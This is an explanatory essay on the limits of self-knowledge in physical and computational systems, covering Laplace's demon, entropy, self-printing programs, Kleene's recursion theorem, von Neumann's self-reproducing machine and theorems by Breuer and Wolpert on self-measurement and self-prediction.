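# Whether a system can know itself completely: limits from self-reference, entropy and computation

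## What complete knowledge of a system would mean

Whether a system can know itself completely is a question about any knower that is part of what it knows, such as a person reflecting on their own mind, a computer with access to its own program, or an observer inside the universe. Discussions of it often start from an 1814 thought experiment by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and that can carry out any calculation on these data. For such an intelligence, in the 1902 English translation of Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers call this intelligence Laplace's demon.

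Laplace's wording leaves out velocities, which the calculation needs because a ball at a given point may be moving left or right. According to van Strien's *Was physics ever deterministic?* (2021), the Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich had included every particle's speed and direction in a similar statement in 1758, and Laplace's version became famous only after Emil Du Bois-Reymond popularised it in an 1872 lecture. Given velocities as well as positions, and forces that vary smoothly enough, a set of particles has only one possible future. Laplace did not expect anyone to calculate it, writing that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence. The passage introduces a book on probability, the tool for reasoning from partial knowledge. Neil Lawrence therefore calls the demon a straw man in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026).

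Laplace also did not say where the demon is. If it observes the world from outside and has no effect on it, its knowledge adds nothing to the world it must describe. A demon inside the world has to keep its records in some of the matter that it is recording, and each new record is one more fact to record. *Physical unknowables* (2007) refers to the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives and so falls further behind with every page. The demon's answers are also events in the world. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, uses this fact to construct a question in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). In plain words, someone asks the demon in the morning, "At noon, will the world be one in which you are not answering yes to this question?" Whether the demon answers yes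 or no at noon, its answer is false. A bystander who watches the demon and keeps quiet can get the answer right.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American, for *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, that a limit of this kind had always seemed pretty obvious, and that Laplace would probably have agreed. He may be right, but the puzzle concerns a single future event, and its implications for the demon's knowledge of the laws, or of where things are now, are much less obvious. The phrase "knowing everything" is too coarse to settle those implications because it doesn't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge.

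### System, state and law of motion

A system is any part of the world that someone chooses to study, or the whole of it. Its state, which physicists also call a microstate, is a full description of it at one moment, down to the smallest parts that matter. Its law of motion is the rule that takes each state to the next. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) illustrates these terms with a simplified fish pond. A number r between 0 and 1 gives the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and the density one week later is 4r(1 − r). A density of 0.3 becomes 0.84 after one week and about 0.54 after two. The rule and the starting density together determine the density in every later week.

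An account complete enough to predict what happens in a system may have to cover more than the system itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors because she notices a bright star. A complete account of the solar system one month earlier would not have included the starlight, which was still on its way. To determine what she does, the account has to cover a sphere one light-month in radius. The entry also distinguishes determinism, the thesis that the state and the laws fix what follows, from predictability, which depends on what a particular predictor can find out and calculate. A world could be deterministic even if no one in it could predict it.

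### Four targets of knowledge

Frigg and colleagues distinguish three powers of Laplace's demon: it knows the true law of motion, observes the true starting state, and calculates without limit. They then give the demon two apprentices who lack some of these powers. The senior apprentice has the true law and unlimited computing power but sees the starting state only roughly, and so must forecast with probabilities. The junior apprentice also has a slightly wrong law. In their fish pond example, the wrong law errs by at most 0.005 in any week. Both apprentices start from the same 1,024 possible densities. After four weeks their forecasts still overlap fairly well, but after eight they have almost nothing in common. A nearly correct law can therefore give badly wrong forecasts, which is one reason to treat knowledge of the rules, the present state and future behaviour as separate.

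The fourth target is understanding. In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. Wilkenfeld's example is a fellow student who memorized a long logical proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one line in the middle, they would have lost the rest, whereas a logician who remembers the plan of the proof can rebuild any line. One objection is that a computer can shrink a file by exploiting accidental repetitions, yet nobody would say it understood the contents. Wilkenfeld replies that compression counts only if a person could actually use it to reconstruct the material. This makes understanding depend on the abilities of whoever understands, a restriction that doesn't apply to the other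 three targets.

A portable music player with 200 songs, set to shuffle, shows how someone can have one of the four without the others. Suppose that its program takes a starting number, called the seed, and uses fixed arithmetic to scramble the song list. An engineer who has the program but not the seed knows the rules but cannot name the next song. The engineer may not have noticed, in several hundred lines of code, that no song comes up twice in a round. A technician who copies every 0 and 1 in the player's circuits at one instant has the present state, but cannot use it without knowing how the chip acts on those digits. A listener who wrote down the order yesterday, when the player started from the same seed, knows the future behaviour of the shuffle without having the program or the seed. The owner has none of this, but has noticed that the player goes through all the songs in a jumbled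 order before repeating any. That is enough for the owner to answer many questions. After fifty songs, for instance, the owner can tell that 150 remain and that a song already played will not return until they are over.

The first three targets take special forms when the system is the knower. A self-description is a representation, inside the system, of the rules or design by which it works. Self-measurement is the attempt by part of a system to record the present state of the whole. Self-prediction is a system's attempt to compute what it will do before doing it. An embedded predictor is any predictor that belongs to the world it predicts, such as Wolpert's demon. Understanding oneself would mean having a short account of oneself that still answers the questions one cares about. Such an account is short because it leaves things out, so "complete" fits understanding less well than it fits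 the other targets. Wilkenfeld also defines understanding only by comparison, as more or less of it.

Philosophers generally use "self-knowledge" more narrowly, for knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, believes or wants (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Self-Knowledge*, 2003). Most philosophers think such knowledge is especially secure, and that people sometimes reach it by a method nobody else can use. Neither feature has much to do with completeness. Descartes argued that a person who attends to their own thinking can be certain that they are thinking, and hence that they exist. That knowledge is as secure as any, but it covers almost nothing. A full recording of one's own brain, read off a scanner, would cover far more, but it would be open to error, and anyone with access to the screen could read it. The strongest thesis in this literature, omniscience about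 one's own mind, holds that being in a mental state is enough for knowing that one is in it. Few if any philosophers now accept it for all mental states. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Kate, who believes a therapist's mistaken claim that she distrusts her mother. Even if the thesis were true, it would not tell Kate anything about her neurons or about what she will do next year.

### Measuring what a knower lacks

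The bit is the unit of missing knowledge. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mathematician Claude Shannon credits the word to J. W. Tukey in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A switch with two stable positions stores one bit, and N switches store N bits because together they have 2 to the power N possible states. For example, ten switches have 1,024 possible states and store ten bits.

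Shannon entropy also covers the common case where the possibilities are not equally likely. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over all the cases and p is the probability of each. H is the average number of yes-or-no answers needed per puzzle to identify the actual case when many such puzzles are solved together. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. An example from Laplace shows how entropy falls as knowledge grows. Of three urns, one holds only black balls and two hold only white ones. Someone who has no idea which urn is the black one lacks about 1.58 bits of information. Learning that urn A is white reduces this to 1 bit, and learning that urn B is also white reduces it to zero. H is zero only when the outcome is certain, so for Laplace's demon it is zero for every question about the world.

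The urns stay the same, and only the person's information changes. Similarly, a stranger who considers every order of the 200 songs equally likely lacks about 1,245 bits of information about the shuffle. The engineer, who knows the program and that the seed is a 32-bit number, lacks at most 32 bits, and the listener with the written list lacks none.

Thermodynamic entropy applies this kind of counting to matter. A macrostate is a description by a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that many microstates share. With four coins, the macrostate "two heads" covers six arrangements and "four heads" only one. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* explains how the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann defined the entropy of a macrostate by the number of microstates that give rise to it. His formula is S = k ln W, where W is that number and k is a constant that gives the result in joules per kelvin.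 When all the microstates are equally likely, this is Shannon's formula in other units. The entropy of a gram of water at room temperature is about 3.89 joules per kelvin, or roughly 4 × 10²³ bits. Someone who knew only the water's temperature and pressure would need that many yes-or-no answers to identify its microstate.

Physicists disagree about how far entropy is a property of matter itself. E. T. Jaynes argued that it depends on what an observer can tell apart. In his example, mixing two varieties of argon doesn't change the entropy if nobody can distinguish them, but it does raise the entropy once somebody finds a substance that dissolves only one of them. As Quanta Magazine reports, the philosopher of science Kenneth Denbigh objected that a view like this would tend to undermine the objectivity of science.

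### Programs and their length

Both entropies measure one case against a range of others. Measuring the information in a single object, without reference to alternatives, requires an exact definition of a program, which the British mathematician Alan Turing supplied in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For example, two instructions are enough to add one to a number written in strokes. If the head reads a stroke, it moves right, and if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. This machine turns three strokes into four in four steps. Its rules are the table, and its state consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the current place in the table. Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a copy of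 the other machine's table. A program can therefore be given as input to another program, or to itself.

Algorithmic information, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output a given description. Choosing a different machine changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the description. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 need only a very short program that prints "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, will almost certainly need a program about as long as the record itself, because short programs are scarce. Fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A short program can still produce output that looks patternless. If the music player reshuffles after every round, a list of a thousand rounds takes over 1.2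 million bits to write out, but the shuffle program and a single seed can regenerate all of it.

Algorithmic information comes close to Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding, but the shortest program has to reproduce every digit, and it doesn't matter whether anyone can follow it. An account that gives understanding can leave out most of the digits, as long as a person can use it to answer the questions at hand.

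### The diagonal argument

Many of the best-known impossibility proofs follow the pattern Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are larger than others. The pattern starts with a numbered list of questions and a list of answerers, each of which answers yes or no to every question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer 1 | yes | no | no |
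| Answerer 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Answerer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Reversed diagonal | no | no | yes |

The bottom row is the diagonal (yes, yes, no) with each entry reversed. It differs from answerer 1 on question 1, from answerer 2 on question 2 and from answerer 3 on question 3, so it matches none of them. If it is added as answerer 4, reversing the longer table's diagonal gives another row that is not on the list. The same construction works on an endless list.

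The pattern becomes self-referential when question n is about answerer n. The reversed row then describes something that does the opposite of what each answerer says about itself. In American Scientist (2016), the computer scientist Noson Yanofsky finds this kind of reversal in the sentence "This sentence is false" and in Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Wolpert's question to the demon has the same form.

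Yanofsky's simplest example is a village with one barber and a strict rule: villagers who cut their own hair may not go to the barber, and those who go to the barber may not cut their own. The barber cannot do one without doing the other, so no village with that rule exists. Barbers and haircuts are still possible, and a village with two barbers could follow the rule. A diagonal argument likewise shows that three assumptions cannot all be true: that the list is complete, that every answerer has to face the question about itself, and that the reversed case can really occur. Which of these to give up depends on the kind of system and the kind of knowledge.

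## Whether a system can contain a full description of itself

A system that contains a full description of itself seems to need an endless series of copies of that description. Suppose a librarian wants a catalogue that fully describes everything in the library. The catalogue is also in the library, so it needs an entry on itself. If that entry has to give the catalogue's full text, it must include a copy of the entry, which must include another copy, and so on without end.

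This regress argument rests on four premises: (1) the description is part of the system; (2) a complete description covers every part, including itself; (3) covering a part means adding a separate representation of it, which must then be covered too; and (4) a finite system has no room for infinitely many representations. Together they imply that no finite system contains a complete description of itself. The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because a catalogue could describe itself with the line "this catalogue, whose text you are reading", and its readers would lack no information.

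### Wholes, parts and maps

*Plotinus and the Identity Theory of Truth* (Galluzzo, 2024) reconstructs a dilemma about self-knowledge from the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Thought can know itself only as a whole or through one of its parts. If the whole does the knowing, nothing is left for it to know. If a part does the knowing, the same question arises about how that part knows itself.

Plotinus, who taught philosophy in Rome in the third century, agreed that one part knowing another does not count as self-knowledge. A being that knows itself in this way, he writes in *The Knowing Hypostases and the Transcendent*, is "merely something that knows something else". His solution concerns the Intellect, a divine principle above the human soul. In the Intellect, the thinker, the act of thinking and the objects of thought are the same, so it thinks itself when it thinks its objects. Plotinus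 admits that being identical with an object is not yet self-knowledge, but he adds that the Intellect's objects are not lifeless like stones, because each is itself an act of thought. Scholars disagree about whether he was answering Sextus. Galluzzo thinks that Plotinus took the Intellect's self-knowledge for granted and used sceptical arguments to work out what it must be like.

Plotinus's solution does away with representation, since he holds that a knower with only a representation of itself would have a copy instead of the reality. Brains and computers cannot know themselves this way, because they store what they know about one part in the state of another. The philosopher Rickles, in *The 'No-Jootsing Theorem' and the Nature of Consciousness*, doubts that anything can. He argues that knowing is a relation between at least two things, so a knower that turns to itself splits into a knower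 and a known, and the knower always stays out of view. Rickles compares the knower to an eye, which can see itself only in images and reflections. A description is a kind of image, so his argument, if sound, rules out direct knowledge of oneself but leaves open how complete an indirect description could be.

The best-known image of the regress is a map. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagines someone levelling a piece of ground in England and drawing on it a perfect map of the country, down to the smallest marking. The map is now part of England, so it must contain a map of itself, and that map must contain another. At a scale of 1 to 1,000, the first map would be about 600 metres long, the second 60 centimetres and the third 0.6 millimetres. The sixth would be smaller than an atom. Royce accepts that nobody could make such a map and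 that it would require endlessly divisible space. The maps would shrink toward a single point, where the map lies exactly on the place it represents.

Royce concluded that anything that represents itself completely must be infinite, not that complete self-representation is impossible. He relied on the German mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition, by which a collection is infinite if its members pair off one to one with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because they pair off with the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, and the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. Dedekind's own example was the realm of his thoughts. He paired each thought with the further thought that it can be an object of his thinking, and these further thoughts are only part of the realm. His proof shows at most that a person could go on reflecting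 forever. Royce held that the self is infinite "in its complete expression", but he made an exception for a person's mental life from one instant to the next.

Dedekind's definition also implies that a finite system cannot be matched one-to-one with only part of itself. Nine coins cannot pair off with ten, and a map inside a finite England cannot have a particle for every particle in the country. This limit applies only to representations that use at least one element for each element they represent. A description can be far smaller than its object if the object has a pattern, as with the short program for a million alternating digits.

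### Comments that lag behind

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle presents the regress as a delay. Commenting on one's own act is a further act, and Ryle holds that the comment cannot be about itself. He calls the condition of anyone who comments on themselves "eternal penultimacy". He describes a singing teacher who mocks a pupil by mimicking each word the pupil sings. The teacher then tries to mimic his own singing in the same way, including the mimicry, and never gets past the first word because each parody is another sound to parody. Similarly, a diarist who wants to record everything he does always has yet to record writing the last entry.

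Ryle concludes that the only act that must escape description is the one now under way. A later comment can always cover what an earlier one missed, so he sees no obstacle in principle to an exhaustive description of yesterday's self. This limit on describing the current act seems right for parodies but is too strong for statements. A diarist can write, "I am making this entry, the last in the book, at nine on Tuesday evening", and the entry records its own making. It omits many details, such as the movements of the pen, but so would an entry about anything else.

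In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) state a version of the regress as a theorem and sketch a proof. They define an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a model that predicts it. They assume that an agent has a limited computing budget, that every process uses at least some minimum amount of it, that information takes time to travel, and that awareness of a process lags behind the process by a limited time. They also assume that a diagram can represent the agent's awareness, with an arrow from each process to any process it is aware of.

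Brcic and Yampolskiy's Proposition 1 is that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on, which would require infinite results from finite resources. Their Theorem 3 is that every agent has internal processes of which it is unaware. If no arrow in the diagram points to a process, the agent is unaware of that process. If every process has an arrow pointing to it, they treat a connected group of processes as one larger process and apply Proposition 1 to it.

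Whether this works depends on whether the arrows can form a circle, with process A aware of B and B aware of A. In a finite diagram without circles, at least one process has no arrow pointing to it, so no process is aware of it. The theorem is therefore true for agents of this kind, and the proof doesn't need the regress. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether circles are possible. If they are, the theorem depends entirely on Proposition 1.

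That proposition assumes that each level of awareness is a separate item that needs its own resources. A single awareness that covered the whole process, itself included, would need them only once. The assumption also fits badly with another of the paper's requirements, that the model be simpler than the process it models. A model that leaves out details doesn't have to spell out every level. Someone who understands that they can reflect on any of their thoughts, including this one, has the whole series in a single thought, much as the rule "add one" covers all the whole numbers. Finite resources alone therefore don't establish that no process can be aware of itself, though this may still be true, because the paper's definition also requires prediction, which raises separate difficulties.

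### A program that prints itself

A quine is a computer program that prints its own complete text without reading it from a file, which makes it a counterexample to the regress. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named these programs after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine.

A program cannot print its own full text simply by quoting it, because the program is always longer than the text inside its quotation marks. In Python, the instruction print("hello") prints the word hello. Printing that instruction requires a longer one, print('print("hello")'), and printing the longer one requires one that is longer still.

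The solution is to use the same text twice. It also works in English:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes exactly the line they have just read. The phrase occurs once without quotation marks, as an order to carry out, and once inside them, as material to copy. A Python version appears in the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes:

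```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name s. The template has a gap, marked %r, where the template itself belongs. (The characters \n start a new line, and %% becomes a single %.) The second line fills the gap with the template in quotation marks and prints the result, which is the same two lines, character for character.

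The 21-character template is enough to regenerate the whole 39-character program because the program consists of the template with the template inserted into it. The template needs only a gap and a rule for filling it, not a further copy of itself. A mapmaker in Royce's England could do something similar by leaving a blank at the map's own location and writing beside it, "insert this sheet here, reduced to fit".

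A program can work with a full description of itself, not only print one on the screen. This follows from a theorem that the American logician Stephen Kleene introduced in 1938. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) puts it informally, saying that a program can have access to its own code. In the University of Waterloo version, for every Turing machine M there is a machine Q that, on any input, does what M would do if it received Q's description along with that input.

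The proof builds Q out of three machines, P, R and M, which run one after another.

1. P writes a fixed text on the tape in front of the input. The text is a description of R and M.
2. R reads this text and works out from it what P must look like. This is easy, because P does nothing except write that text.
3. R joins the description of P to the description of R and M, so that the tape now holds a description of all of Q.
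4. M starts work with that description in front of it.

Like the template in the Python program, P's text has two roles. It describes R and M, and R uses it to reconstruct P. Since M can be any machine, a program can do more than display its description. For example, it can count its own instructions or compress its own text. The shuffle program in the music player contains no description of itself, but another program exists that plays the same songs in the same order and does contain one. Some proofs that no program can predict what every program will do also use a program's access to its own code.

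The physicist Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, derives a self-describing program from Kleene's theorem in a few lines. Suppose that all possible programs stand in a numbered list, and write F(i, x) for the output of program number i on input x. For any number y, it is easy to write a program that ignores its input and outputs y. Call the number of this program r(y), so that

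F(r(y), x) = y for every input x.

Normally r(y) is different from y. The program that outputs 5, for example, is unlikely to be fifth on the list. Kleene's theorem, in the form that Svozil uses, concerns any computable rule that turns program numbers into program numbers. For each such rule there is at least one number n such that program n and the program into which the rule turns it always behave alike. For the rule r, this means that

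F(n, x) = F(r(n), x) = n.

Program n therefore outputs its own number, which identifies every instruction in the program. The program corresponds to the point on Royce's map that lies exactly on the place it represents.

Svozil concludes that a deterministic system can contain a complete theory of itself if it can imitate any Turing machine. He says such a theory would not make the system omniscient, since some of the system's behaviour would remain unpredictable. The system also might not be able to find the theory, because there is no general method for a system to infer its own rules from observation.

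### A machine that builds itself

A program number identifies a program only for someone who has the list. Likewise, the Python quine runs only with an interpreter, the software that carries out Python instructions, and does not describe that interpreter. In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann outlined a machine whose description also covers the machinery that reads it. He was asking how a machine could build another as complicated as itself.

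Von Neumann's machine has three components. A constructor builds any machine whose blueprint it receives. A copier duplicates any blueprint. A controller starts the constructor, then the copier, then places the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the three components receive a blueprint of themselves, they produce a second machine just like the first, with its own copy of the blueprint.

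The blueprint describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. If it had to describe itself, the regress would return. Von Neumann prevents this by using the blueprint in two ways. The constructor interprets it as instructions, and the copier reproduces it mark by mark without interpreting it. He pointed out that there is no vicious circle, because the design of the three components is complete before anyone draws up the blueprint. Living cells use DNA in two similar ways, following it as instructions for making proteins and copying it letter by letter before they divide.

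Sextus's dilemma omits the case in which two parts together account for the whole but neither does so alone. Here, the blueprint describes the machinery and the machinery reproduces the blueprint. Even so, the blueprint leaves some things out, because it specifies which parts to connect and how but assumes that the surroundings supply those parts and that the parts work.

### What the description leaves out

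A system can contain a finite, exact description of the rules by which it works. A single finite example is enough to refute the regress argument, which was meant to rule out a complete self-description in any finite system. It is logically possible for people to have an exact description of the rules by which their own brains work, but whether they do is a question for neuroscience.

A system can contain an exact description of itself without understanding it. The Python quine prints its own text correctly, but it can't be used to answer questions about that text. Similarly, a language can contain a full account of its own grammar without being able to define which of its sentences are true. The logician Kurt Gödel made this point about languages and regarded it as the true reason why some statements of arithmetic are undecidable. Svozil quotes his remark from a book by von Neumann on self-reproducing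 machines.

Another common objection is that a quine gives only its source code, the program's text. It omits the voltages in the circuits, the contents of the main memory, and the numbers in the processor's registers, the small stores that hold whatever the processor is working on. One reply is that every description stops at some level, and even a full list of voltages would leave out individual electrons. For questions about the rules, the source code is the right level and is complete.

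Answering other questions requires knowing the system's state as well as its rules. For example, the engineer who has the music player's program still needs the seed to name the next song. A program can save a copy of its memory and examine that, but the copy shows an earlier state and takes up memory of its own. The method behind the quine does not help much either, because it relies on the programmer being free to choose a program with the right pattern, and the contents of a memory at a given moment may have no pattern.

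## Whether a system can measure its own present state

Any record that a system keeps of its own state takes up part of that state. Suppose a machine has 20 bits of memory and uses 5 of them for this record. The machine has 1,048,576 possible states, but the record has only 32 possible readings, so each reading corresponds to 32,768 states. A reading specifies the record's own 5 bits and leaves the other 15 undetermined.

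A record is more informative if it matches something outside itself. If the machine copies five of its other bits into the record, a reading of 10110 gives the values of those five bits as well as the record's own. The remaining ten bits are unknown, so each reading is compatible with 1,024 states. That is far fewer than before, but the record cannot be used to tell them apart.

### Breuer's theorem

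Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves a general theorem that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The observer can be a person, an instrument or a few bits of memory. R(s) denotes the observer's state when the whole system is in state s. In the 20-bit machine, R(s) is the reading of the record. The proof needs two conditions.

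- **Overlap.** The observer is only a part of the system, and at least two different states of the whole, s and t, agree on that part, so that R(s) = R(t).
- **Consistency.** A state that the observer infers from a record must agree with that record. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) makes this part of the definition of an "inference map", the rule that leads from the observer's state to a state of the whole.

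The consistency condition is hard to deny, because a record that now reads 10110 cannot be evidence that the machine is now in a state where the record reads 00000.

Suppose that a reading r identified s and a reading q identified t. By consistency, r must be R(s) and q must be R(t). By overlap, R(s) and R(t) are the same, so r and q are the same reading. One reading cannot identify two different states, so the observer cannot identify both s and t. It could always infer s from r, but it would then be wrong whenever the actual state was t.

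The proof compares possible states at a single moment and uses no law of motion, so it applies to both deterministic and random systems. It also assumes nothing about what the states consist of. In quantum mechanics, two particles can be entangled, so that the state of the pair involves more than the states of the two particles taken separately. Some different states of a pair look the same to anyone who measures only one particle, because they differ only in the correlations between the two. If the observer takes the place of one of the particles, the observer's own state does not determine which joint state is the actual one. Breuer concludes that observers cannot measure such correlations between themselves and an outside system. Physicists call these EPR correlations, after a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen.

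An account of an earlier state does not have to meet the consistency condition, because the record may have had different contents at that time. Suppose that at midnight an engineer copies all 20 bits of the machine into 20 blank bits and attaches these to it. The enlarged machine then contains an exact account of the smaller machine's state at midnight. Ryle's view that nothing in principle prevents a complete description of yesterday's self therefore holds, as long as the self can keep acquiring blank storage.

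Some physicists make the stronger claim that a system cannot measure itself at all. This is a principle of relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation in which a system has a state only relative to another system. According to *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023), Carlo Rovelli has claimed that the principle follows from certain impossibility theorems, but others have challenged the derivation. The paper therefore adopts the principle as an axiom. Breuer's result does not establish this principle, because it allows an observer to distinguish states of the whole that differ in the observer's own part. *Logic meets Wigner's Friend (and their Friends)* (2023) also finds no reason to deny that observers can know their own state, if "state" means their memory of past measurement results.

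### Systems with few possible states

The theorem does not apply to a system that fails the overlap condition. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* argues that indistinguishable states always exist because an observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or ways of varying, than the system that contains it. That conclusion does not follow if the rest of the system cannot vary independently of the observer.

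A lift's floor display, for example, has fifteen lamps, one for each floor, and a four-bit memory that holds the number of the lit lamp. Exactly one lamp is lit at any time. Together the lamps and memory have 19 bits, which allow 524,288 combinations. If the wiring ensures that the memory always matches the lit lamp, only 15 of these combinations occur, each with a different number in the memory. The contents of the memory, which is a small part of the display, therefore identify the state of the whole display, including the memory itself.

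The 20-bit machine can do the same if it uses half of its memory for the record. Ten bits that copy the other ten are enough to determine all twenty. However, the machine can then be in only 1,024 different states instead of more than a million.

Both exceptions depend on a coarse description, in which a lamp is simply on or off. The lamp's atoms can move in an enormous number of ways, which a four-bit memory does not track. Recording the microstate of even a gram of water would take an enormous number of bits, and the matter that stored them would have its own microstate. The overlap condition holds for any realistic observer at this level of detail. A complete record of the present state is possible at the coarser level that engineers usually care about, and simple devices such as the lift display have one.

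### Measurement as disturbance

Even if a system has enough room to record its own state, one part must act on another to make the record, and this may change the state being recorded. Svozil bases a diagonal argument on the assumption that a measurement always changes the result it is meant to find. Applying each measurement to itself gives the diagonal. The disturbance changes every entry on it, and none of the system's measurements can produce the resulting row.

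Svozil accepts that the assumption is doubtful in classical physics. A very light pendulum coupled to a very heavy one responds to the heavy one's motion while hardly affecting it, and there is no lower limit to this disturbance. Quantum mechanics does set a limit, because two systems cannot interact by exchanging less than one quantum of action. Breuer's theorem would hold even for measurements that disturbed nothing.

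A disturbance does not spoil a measurement if the observer knows its size and can correct for it. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, describe a simplified world in which no observer can make this correction, even though the laws are deterministic and essentially classical. Observers in this world are the same kind of physical system as the objects they study, and have positions and momenta like those of particles. An observer's knowledge depends entirely on its own positions, which work like the needle of a gauge. It has no direct access to its own momenta.

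In the simplest interaction, the needle moves by an amount equal to the object's position, so the observer can read off that position. The same interaction changes the object's momentum by an amount equal to the needle's momentum, which the observer doesn't know. Fankhauser and colleagues prove that no other interaction allowed in this world avoids the problem. An observer can learn an object's position or its momentum but not both at once, so it can never learn the object's complete state.

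In this world, observers are ignorant of other things because they are ignorant of themselves. However, they are ignorant of their own momenta by definition, not as a result of the proof. Fankhauser and colleagues add that an observer might still learn about its momenta indirectly, depending on the laws of its world.

### A question that a device cannot answer

The lift display has a complete record of its own state, but even if someone gave it the means to answer questions, it would fail to answer one about that state. Wolpert (2007) proves in *Physical limits of inference* that there is such a question for every device that observes, predicts or remembers.

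Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, and let u be one of these histories. Wolpert defines an inference device as a pair of functions on U. The setup function X(u) gives the way the device is configured in history u, including the question that someone puts to it. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. A quantity that the device might report on, such as today's weather, is another function, Γ(u). The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a possible setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

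Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

A box has a lamp and a dial marked "cold", "mild" and "hot". The box infers the weather if each dial position guarantees that the lamp lights up in that weather and stays dark otherwise.

Wolpert's Proposition 1(ii) states that for any device there is a two-valued quantity that it does not infer, such as the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup for each of Y's two values. The setup for −1 would have to guarantee that Y(u) = 1 if Y(u) = −1, and that Y(u) = −1 if Y(u) = 1. No history meets this requirement, so there is no such setup. This is Wolpert's puzzle for Laplace's demon, reduced to the question "Will you answer no?" To answer correctly, the box would need a dial position at which the lamp was lit if and only if it was dark.

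The same question can be asked without mentioning the device. Suppose a computer makes a prediction at nine o'clock about the state of the universe at noon. Let H be the set of noon states that follow, by the laws of physics, from all the possible nine o'clock states in which the computer's screen shows "yes". The computer is asked, "Will the state of the universe at noon lie outside H?" In a classical, deterministic universe, where different states never merge into one, the noon state lies outside H exactly when the screen does not show "yes" at nine. The computer must therefore again predict whether it will answer "no".

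Extra computing time doesn't help, and neither does a program that already contains the correct answer. The same argument applies whenever the event happens, so it limits memory if the question is about the state of the universe at dawn, and observation if it is about the state at nine o'clock itself. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert adds that the limits would hold in a finite classical universe without chaos, and even for agents with more computing power than any Turing machine.

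However, the proposition concerns a fact in plain view, since anyone who looks at the box can see whether its lamp is lit. The box can even answer the question "Is your lamp lit?" correctly, since it is right whichever answer it gives. It fails only because weak inference requires it to answer the opposite question as well. Wolpert requires this because he thinks knowing something should involve being able to answer whatever question someone asks about it. A rock on the moon is warmer in sunlight than in shade, but it would be odd to say that the rock knows whether it is in sunlight, since it cannot answer questions about it. The requirement is reasonable, but the failure it exposes is much smaller than that of the 20-bit machine, whose record lacks the information needed to distinguish one state from another.

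The limit also applies to each device separately. By Wolpert's Corollary 1(ii), for any quantity there is some device that infers it. Another box with its own lamp could report whether the first lamp was dark, but there would be a question about its own lamp that it could not answer. A device here is only a pair of mathematical functions, though, and nothing guarantees that anyone could build it. Wolpert claims only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". He writes that these limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to answer a particular set of questions, not every possible one.

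### Adding a monitor

A system can add components to monitor the part of its state that is missing from its record. In the 20-bit machine with ten open bits, ten new bits could copy the open ones. The result would be a 30-bit machine in which 15 bits copy the other 15 and none remain open. This count includes only the bits that store the copies. A physical machine also needs a mechanism to do the copying, and that mechanism's state is part of the machine's state too.

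Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, argue that no amount of monitoring can complete a system's model of itself, because monitoring requires extra machinery. They model a system and its environment as exchanging bits across a boundary. To get meaningful information from these bits, the system needs a physical standard of comparison, called a quantum reference frame, as someone measuring a length needs a metre stick. Building a frame that reads m bits takes more than m bits. Fields and colleagues put the number at about m² log₂ m in the simplest case, so a frame that reads 8 bits would need about 192.

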